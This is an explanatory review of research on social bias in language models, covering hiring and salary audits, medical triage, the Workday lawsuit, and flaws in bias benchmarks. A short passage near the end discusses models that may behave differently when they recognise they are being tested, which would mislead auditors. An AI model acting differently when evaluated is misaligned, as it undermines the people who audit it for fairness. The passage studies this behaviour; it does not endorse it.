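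A larger study from Bocconi University in Milan, *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026), examined what happens when models both write and screen CVs. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models as Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 US occupations, an average of 60 per model and occupation. The researchers varied the applicant's gender and kept the other instructions the same.

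The women's CVs more often mentioned friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After removing names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, the researchers trained a separate program to guess whether the model had written a CV for a woman or a man. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, this figure applies to CVs that models invented. A model has less room to fall back on stereotypes when an applicant supplies real jobs and achievements, and the differences in content shrank when the researchers supplied details of education and experience.

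The models then scored the CVs. Averaged over all occupations, women's and men's scores were almost equal. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by a similar margin where they hold more than 80 percent. These two gaps cancel out in the average. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that this explains why earlier studies disagreed.

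The team's own earlier results may be an example. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), an abstract that appears to describe the same project, reported that models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. A different mix of occupations could produce that overall result even if the models' behaviour had not changed, though it may have.

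A small difference in scores can matter when an employer sets a cut-off. In a simulated hiring process for the most male-dominated occupations, men's rate of advancing to the next stage was 4.8 percentage points higher than women's. If scores follow a bell curve and half of all applicants advance, a gap of this size requires men's and women's average scores to differ by only 0.12 standard deviations, which would be very hard to notice in individual scores.

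The models could score an identical CV differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. The wording that models had chosen for women and men also contributed to the gaps in scores. Of the two, only the wording is an indirect cue. An employer could remove the gender label before screening, but would still receive CVs whose content a model had already adapted to the applicant's gender.

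When told the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries 1.6 percent lower on average for women than for men, or about $79 a month less on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. Antipov reports that when a first name was the only cue, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 suggested more.

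The experiments used invented applicants, so the callback gap does not estimate how many women have lost interviews, but the results do show that a simple instruction is a poor remedy. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. That increase was about seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations, and it also appeared in occupations where women already had the advantage.

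## Unequal treatment when models make decisions about people

In the Bocconi study, models both wrote and scored the CVs. Researchers isolate bias in the decision itself with a paired audit, in which the counterfactual pair is two job applications that usually differ only in the name. In the largest US study to test employers this way, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021. Distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

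Models are easier to audit for discrimination than employers are. An employer might notice two identical CVs under different names, so economists vary the details and compare averages over many applications. A model processes applications independently if they are sent in separate requests, so a tester can change only the name.

### Names and callbacks in 14 models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired audit on 14 models from eight companies. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level US jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The callback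 gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes", in percentage points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

McNemar's test checks whether such a gap could be due to chance. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss. The test statistic is

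(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so a value of 186 is almost certainly not due to chance. The four pairs for each advert are not fully independent, but when Gao and colleagues allowed for this, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap was still 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They tested gender in the same way, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. Here are the results for eight of the models, where positive gaps favour White names or men:

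| Model | Year | Said "yes" in race test | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
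| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by more than chance would explain, and four showed no clear gap. After a correction for testing so many models, the nine fell to seven. In the gender test, ten of the 12 later models favoured women and two showed no gap.

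Most of these gaps easily pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5 advanced about 92 percent of White-named applicants and 90 percent of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. The one exception is the gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, a ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's gap as at least as large as the one among real employers, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. The employers in the field experiment contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 2.1 points lowered a Black applicant's chances by about 8 percent. GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for 91 percent of applicants, so its gap lowered a Black applicant's chances by only about 2 percent. The gap might be quite different if the model had to be selective.

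A model can also have a callback gap near zero and still treat many individual applicants unequally. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, favoring each race in about half of them. Because it advanced so few people, nearly half of its callbacks went to someone whose counterpart, identical except for the name, was rejected. Some of these differences may be noise, since online services can return different answers to the same request. Comparing two names from the same racial group would help show how much.

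### Does post-training explain the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 reproduced a bias in its pretraining data, that post-training then pushed later models too far the other way, and that the newest models are moving towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. That would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

It's also risky to draw conclusions about a whole generation from GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023 in the audit. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 2, released the same year, tended to favour women and non-White people in hypothetical decisions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of roughly that period on 120 CVs. Across all the models, women were about 14 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same CV.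 So a preference for women was probably not new in 2024.

Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, which could indicate a common cause in post-training. Their published figures offer little support for this pattern. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models, and it disappears when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

The test was narrow. Every model got the same prompt, which gave the company, job title, location and date of the advert but no job description. Models had to answer in one word, and the researchers turned off reasoning for the GPT-5 family. These choices could strongly affect the results. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to give reasons, the models became 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details about the employer and found gaps of up to 12 points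 in favour of Black and female candidates. The results of Gao and colleagues also contain an unexplained inconsistency. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 percent of applicants in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test, even though both used the same prompt.

The finding that later models don't favour White names still holds across eight companies, which makes it fairly convincing for quick yes-or-no decisions of this kind. A smaller audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias linked to names that signal race or ethnicity, or to Indian surnames that signal caste. With so few CVs, though, it could easily have missed a gap of one or two points.

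### Audits that found bias against women and non-White applicants

Keita and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they tested salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates for the male versions were on average 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher than for the female versions. Men had an advantage in every racial group, while differences between the groups varied more from model to model.

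Both audits tested GPT-4o mini. It advanced women more often than men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but as a recruiter it estimated $899 more for the male versions here. A model can be slightly more likely to select women for interviews and still associate them with lower salaries. Gerszberg and colleagues found both patterns in one study, where most models hired women more often and rated them as more qualified but recommended lower pay for them. The Bocconi researchers also found lower salary recommendations for women, in models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

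Gao and colleagues changed only the name, while Keita and colleagues also changed the title, pronouns and some of the description. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Those are arguably different jobs, and a recruiter could legitimately expect them to have different salaries.

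To separate these influences, Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 CVs with four of the models. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap. The male-style descriptions raised the estimate in every case. Part of the gap is therefore a response to gender itself, and the rest comes from wording that real CVs may or may not contain.

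The September 2026 study by Kitahara and Yamaguchi found bias against both women and non-White candidates, but its design differed even more because it used small models and explicitly labelled each candidate's race or gender. The researchers also had the models play job seekers, and adverts that emphasised cultural fit and tradition made those playing non-White applicants express less interest in the job. This kind of bias could reduce the number of non-White applicants before screening begins, for example if a job site uses a model to recommend vacancies. The result is weaker evidence about large models that see only a name.

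### New stereotypes about invented groups

All these audits look for biases that a model might have learned from its training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, showed that models can also form new biases. The study, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It used a game from an earlier psychology experiment, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*.

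The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one job is open and one person from each group applies. The model picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point for a success. The vacancies fall into four classes, represented by jobs such as lawyer, doctor, childcare aide and janitor. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model doesn't know this.

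If the model hires a Tufa as a doctor and the hire succeeds, another Tufa looks like the safest choice when a vacancy for a psychiatrist comes up. Hiring that second Tufa can give the model more evidence that Tufas do well in such jobs, but none about the other three groups. If a Weki fails as a lawyer, the model may never hire another Weki for similar work, so it can't discover that the failure was bad luck. Researchers call this a failure of exploration, because the model tries too few alternatives to learn that they are just as good.

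Wu and colleagues measured how evenly each group's hires were spread over the four job classes. Their stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of these distributions in bits. It is 0 if every group is spread evenly over all four classes, 1 if each group is split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring gives about 0.25 rather than 0, because with only 40 hires, chance makes the spread somewhat uneven.

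People who played the game scored 0.84, so they also sorted equal groups into different jobs. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that the study tested 15 models. The leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 1.83, while Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to people, with 0.89 when it reasoned first. Newer and larger models generally scored higher than older ones from the same family. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models settle on a pattern sooner because they draw more precise conclusions from past results.

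The models might have had an existing preference for the sound of a name or its place in the list, so the researchers compared separate runs of the game. In most models, the groups ended up in different jobs from run to run, which suggests that the stereotypes came from chance events in the game. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception when it answered without reasoning. Its assignments were much more similar between runs, so an existing preference probably explains part of its very high score of 1.79.

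With equal chances everywhere, any strategy earns 36 points on average, so nothing in the instructions rewarded an even spread. When Wu and colleagues added a bonus that shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of jobs, almost every model spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. Simply asking models to be fair worked less well. But such a bonus can lead to fewer successful hires if applicants from different groups differ in relevant ways, such as education.

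Real employers know much more about applicants than which group they belong to. In a similar game about where to settle refugees, adding details of age and education cut the index by 0.70 on average, and most models' assignments were close to random. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.6. Employers also rarely learn within minutes whether a hire succeeded. The risk is greatest for an agent that keeps a record of past decisions and learns from it. A paired audit would not detect this bias, because the model receives each CV in a separate request with no history.

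### Four million real applications

Audits with invented applicants can show that a cue changes a decision, but not what happens to real people. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, which the software company pymetrics had assessed for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's tool does not use a language model. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random players, and the classifier recommends applicants who resemble the employees. The study is therefore evidence about automated hiring in general, and its results may not carry over to models that read CVs.

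Across all applications, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found that 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 that chance was unlikely to explain. For Asian applicants, the figure was 47 of 883.

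Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how an average can hide such gaps. Suppose a tool recommends 50 percent of White applicants for both warehouse and finance jobs, but 70 percent of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30 percent for finance jobs (invented figures). If each group applies equally to both kinds of job, the tool recommends 50 percent of each group overall, even though it recommends Black applicants for finance jobs at only 0.6 times the rate of White applicants.

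About 26 percent of all applications from Black people went to the 82 positions. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group in every affected position, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. These gaps arose even though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model and the games contain no direct information about race.

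These figures don't show that the tool broke the law or misjudged anyone. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and only about 40 percent of applicants had stated their race. They also lacked records of the employers' final decisions, although they think employers usually reject people the tool doesn't recommend.

When many employers use one supplier, there is also a risk that they all reject the same person. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendations. If the ten decisions were independent, with the average rejection rate of about 42 percent, only about 0.02 percent of people would be rejected every time. This comparison is rough, because people who apply for ten jobs may choose more selective ones, but Bommasani and colleagues also found an excess after accounting for each position's rejection rate. One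 reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a bad performance affects every application in that period. The data can't rule out that some applicants were correctly rejected every time. Employers that rely on the same language model could face a similar problem, since its mistakes about an applicant would tend to recur at each company.

### Decisions about patients

Medical studies have an advantage over most hiring audits, because researchers can compare a model's answer with what doctors consider appropriate. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version gave no social information, and the other 31 described the patient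 as, for example, Black, homeless, gay or wealthy.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinically justified. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients.

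An unnecessary scan or psychiatric assessment takes time and can do harm, so the group that is recommended more treatment isn't always the favoured one. Some social information is also medically relevant. A homeless patient, for example, may have nowhere safe to recover. It is much harder to find a medical reason for recommending more scans to high-income patients with the same symptoms. Like the hiring audits, the study examined models' recommendations, many of which doctors might reject, rather than the treatment that patients received.

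### The Workday case

The main legal test of automated hiring in the United States is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of organisations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs he applied for. Mobley argues that it is still liable as the employers' agent, and the court let the case proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age discrimination claim.

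In June 2026 a federal judge also allowed claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). By September the plaintiffs were seeking permission to sue on behalf of a much larger class of applicants (BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability.

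Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises both filings. The disputed features compare CVs with job adverts, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. The reported filings do not show whether any of these features uses a language model. Workday says that each customer decides whether to turn them on, that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

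Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the rates of these outcomes could still differ between the two groups of employers.

The pymetrics results could help either side in a dispute like this. They show that serious gaps can exist even when a supplier's overall figures look fair, but that these gaps may affect only some jobs, which makes it harder to treat millions of applicants as a single class. The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. On 9 March 2027, Judge Rita Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion for class status and Workday's motion to break up the age group.

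## Whether a bias test measures what it claims to measure

Hiring audits disagree about which groups language models favour, sometimes for the same model. Some of that disagreement may come from the audits themselves. Researchers judge tests by two standards borrowed from psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when someone repeats it or changes a detail that shouldn't matter. A test can be reliable without being valid, as shoe size would be if someone used it to measure reading ability.

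### Faulty items

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined the items in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two tests of how programs interpret pronouns. An item can measure stereotyping only if it contains a real stereotype and its versions differ in nothing else that matters. Many items failed one of these conditions. The title refers to an item in which "Norwegian" describes a fish, not people. Depending on the benchmark, 0 to 58 percent of the items had none of the problems on the paper's list.

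The faults in test items can be subtle. In StereoSet's item about girls and boys, the stereotype "soft" and its supposed opposite, "determined", could both describe the same person. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) cites a CrowS-Pairs item that compares the claim that people in trailer parks are alcoholics with the same claim about people in mansions. The item is supposed to test for bias about income, but a trailer park also suggests a region and a way of life.

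Nangia and colleagues had got much better results than the 2021 review when they checked CrowS-Pairs themselves. Crowdworkers approved 80 percent of a sample of its items and 62 percent of a sample from StereoSet. The two checks used different standards, and the review counted an item as affected if it had even one flaw. A flawed item isn't necessarily useless, so the true share of useless items probably lies between the two results.

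Flawed test items can make a model look either more or less biased than it is. Suppose 40 percent of the items measure nothing, so the model's choices on them split evenly, and the model prefers the stereotype in 70 percent of the sound items. Its overall score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62 percent, which understates the bias. Items with a systematic fault, such as stereotyped words that are more common than the alternatives, can push the score either way.

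### Scores that predict little about applications

Researchers who reduced bias in word vectors long assumed that programs built on those vectors would become fairer too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study that had confirmed this, and tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made hundreds of versions of English and Spanish word vectors, some more biased than the originals and some less, and built programs on them. The English programs either worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech, while the Spanish programs only detected hate speech. They then compared each version's score on WEAT, the association test for word vectors, with how much the program's performance differed between groups.

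The two measures were positively correlated in only a few settings. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate with vectors from the word2vec algorithm but absent with those from fastText. For the share of English hate speech that the detector caught, the correlation was positive when the researchers altered finished vectors and negative when they altered the training text. They found no positive correlation for gender bias in Spanish.

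Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two measures often covered different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT word list is about maths and the arts, while the pronoun test is about jobs such as physician and secretary. They drew new word lists from the applications' own test data and found moderate to high correlations with some measures of application bias, but little or none with others. The mismatch therefore explains some, but not all, of the earlier failures. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) examined 19 newer models of the BERT and GPT-2 type. It also corrected for mismatches and still found that the two kinds of measure did not necessarily correlate.

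Lum and colleagues compared three artificial tests of gender and occupation with three realistic writing tasks across seven post-trained models. The tasks were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. Using the artificial tests to pick the least biased model for a writing task would have been no better than picking at random. The writing tasks were also largely uncorrelated with one another, so even a realistic test may be a poor guide to bias in a different use.

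With only seven models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so this study could easily have missed a moderate one. Unreliable tests also lower the observed correlation. In the standard model of test scores, it equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, two perfectly correlated biases will show a correlation of only 0.5. These studies are a strong argument against declaring a hiring tool fair because it passed an association test, but they are weaker evidence that associations have no effect on applications.

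### Biased scoring programs

Researchers often score text for toxicity with another program, which can itself be biased. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the toxicity classifier Perspective gave higher scores to sentences that mentioned marginalised groups, and to some that mentioned particular people's names. Lucas Dixon and colleagues had described a likely cause in 2018. In their training data, the word "gay" appeared in about 3 percent of the comments that people had labelled toxic but only 0.5 percent of all comments, so a classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

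Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless sentences about straight people and 12 percent of harmless sentences about gay people (invented figures). A model that writes equally harmless text about both groups will appear to have a bias of 9 percentage points. Its developer could lower the average toxicity score by making the model write about gay people less often, but that would not improve the model.

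Replacing the group's name with a neutral placeholder before scoring removes much of this error. It doesn't correct the extra errors these filters make on African American English, so a test that relies on one could count dialect as hostility.

### How much depends on the question

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, proposed that the format of an audit can reverse its result. He gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education under names that signalled race and gender. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking several requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among a set of applicants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the names, and $121 if they also differed in other ways, which disguised the purpose of the test.

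In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applications at a time, with ties allowed. To disguise the purpose of some rankings, the researchers mixed strong and weak applications but gave every group the same mix and the same positions in the list.

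The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, about half the 0.090-point advantage in Lukk's study, and the yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points. The largest ranking penalty Lukk found was 0.067 places, for Asian applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring, but not in lending or medicine.

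Vohra and Ravikiran mainly tested for a reversal for Black applicants, but Lukk had found only an advantage in ratings for that group, with no ranking penalty. Their rankings also allowed ties, unlike those in many earlier audits, and some of the reversal may depend on forcing a choice. When they reran Lukk's requests on their five models, both results were in the same direction as his, but either could have been due to chance. The new study is good evidence that the reversal isn't universal, but weak evidence that the original finding was wrong.

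The study offers limited evidence for its title's suggestion that the audit matters more than the applicant's group. Being first in the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The study also doesn't separate how much of any measured gap is caused by the model and how much by the test. An auditor can cancel out the effect of position by putting every group first equally often, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

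The researchers nearly reported a much larger effect by mistake. With a reworded instruction, the average rating was 3.01 for Black-named applicants and 3.43 for White-named ones. But their schedule had accidentally given weaker applications to the Black names in that part of the study. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording was almost exactly zero.

Other studies have found large effects of wording, partly because they changed more than a phrase. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. Some prompts asked for the first word that came to mind, and others asked for the first "gendered pronoun". The models favoured "they" more and "he" less when the prompt resembled a gender test. Gao and Kreiss estimate that changing the prompt changed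 the pronoun in about half of all cases. Some change is to be expected, because asking for a pronoun is a different question from asking for any word. Their results for two published gender benchmarks are more worrying, because prompts that drew more attention to gender shifted the bias scores and sometimes reversed them.

Tang and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the layout. They combined 11 ways of presenting the answer choices with two orders for the answer and the explanation, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times. On BBQ, layout accounted for a median of 55 percent of the variation in a model's score on questions that the text answers, and 61 percent on ambiguous ones. Chance alone would produce about 19 percent in this design. These figures compare layout with the random variation between repeated runs of one model, so they don't show how much layout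 contributes to differences between models.

The layout of a test still affects its results enough to matter. On ambiguous questions about age, GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 depending on the layout. Model rankings changed too, and some models moved from one end to the other. A bias score from a single layout is therefore weak evidence that one model is fairer than another.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that a model's bias score can depend as much on whether it reasons before answering as on whether it judges people one at a time or side by side. On BBQ's gender questions without the "unknown" option, GPT-oss-120b had a bias score of 0.23 when it reasoned step by step and 0.02 when it had to answer at once. The quick answers weren't necessarily fairer, because the researchers presented the two people in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option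 would score zero.

Reasoning appears to have the opposite effect on word association tests. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower scores with reasoning, but leaves open whether the models became less biased or only did better on that task.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also checked whether how often models decline to answer is a good way to compare them. They ranked models by how often each chose "prefer not to answer", and separately by how evenly each treated the groups when it had to choose. On BBQ, the two rankings had no models in common in their top fives. A developer could therefore move a model up the first ranking by training it to decline more often, without changing the choices it makes when it does answer.

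### Models that have seen or recognise the test

BBQ's questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic have used it to test their models. If the questions are in a model's training data, the model could learn to choose "unknown" for any question in the same style. Marcuzzi and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, because they changed the format of the questions and found similar patterns in many models. But they didn't measure how much of the benchmark had leaked into training data. A tester could do so by writing new questions of the same kind. If a model did much better on the published ones, leakage would be a likely reason.

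A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test. This could explain why Lukk found smaller gaps when requests differed only in the name. But a model with no racial preference would also treat otherwise identical requests equally. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models ranked all four applications equally whenever they differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models described 89 percent of both kinds of request as tests of fairness or bias when asked afterwards what the request was for. The experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of the applications being otherwise identical.

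Whether a model recognizes a bias test is hard to measure. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of several answers, the models chose it for 70 percent of the disguised rankings, but also for 74 percent of rankings in which all the names came from the same group, so there was no bias to detect. When the models had to answer in their own words, they identified only 2 percent of the disguised rankings as fairness tests. The multiple-choice question probably prompted that answer.

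Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias. The bias came from the models' own values and did not clearly concern social groups, so the result may not carry over to hiring or stereotypes. Without the added sentence, most models showed little sign of recognising the test. Gao and Kreiss caution against assuming that models are aware of being tested at all, because a model could just have learned that text resembling a gender test tends to contain more neutral pronouns.

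### What an imperfect test can still detect

Defenders of these tests can reply that a flawed measure is often good enough to detect a large change. If a model's score is the bias b plus an error e from the test, then the change from one model to the next is

(b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁).

If a bias test has the same error for two models, the error cancels out when their scores are compared. A tester who keeps the questions, layout and decoding settings fixed can therefore learn something from the difference, even if neither score is accurate.

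The change also has to be large compared with random error. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the medical rankings. They measured a gap of 0.25 as 0.19 and a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, both clearly different from zero. They measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but with so much uncertainty that it could have been chance, and most of the disputed racial gaps are smaller than that.

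Errors are less likely to cancel out when the second model's training data included the test, or when its developer trained it to do well on similar questions. Either could explain part of the rise in BBQ accuracy since 2021.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered word vectors without reliably changing the bias of the programs built on them, so even a large, real change in one part of a system can leave the system's bias unchanged.

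## The argument that web-scale training data favours dominant views

Explanations of bias in language models usually start with the pretraining data. In the fourth section of their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues argue that a dataset can take in much of the web and still overrepresent the views of society's dominant groups, which they call "hegemonic" views. Their argument has five premises:

1. Access to the internet is unequal. Younger people and people in developed countries write more of its text than their share of the population would suggest.
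2. The sites that developers rely on attract an even narrower range of people. In 2016, 67 percent of US Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls.
3. Moderation drives some people away. In several cases on Twitter, people who had received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs.
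4. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, tend to find pages that many other pages link to. They are less likely to find, for example, the blogs where some older people discuss age discrimination.
5. Filters remove some of the text that remains. The developers of one large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words concern sex, and some, such as "twink", are common in online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people.

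Bender and colleagues conclude that a dataset's size doesn't guarantee its diversity. They want developers to choose what to include, and to seek out communities that are underrepresented online, instead of collecting everything and removing the worst of it later.

### Why more text does not correct the sample

The conclusion is right as a point about sampling. Suppose, for illustration, that a group makes up 10 percent of a population, and that its text is 80 percent as likely as anyone else's to get through each of the five steps. The group then supplies 0.1 × 0.8⁵ / (0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9), or 3.5 percent, of the dataset. Collecting ten times as much text in the same way would not change that share, because a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias.

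More text does help in another way, because the absolute amount from each group grows. This may partly explain why larger models predict African American English better than smaller ones do. However, Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models are also more prejudiced against its speakers.

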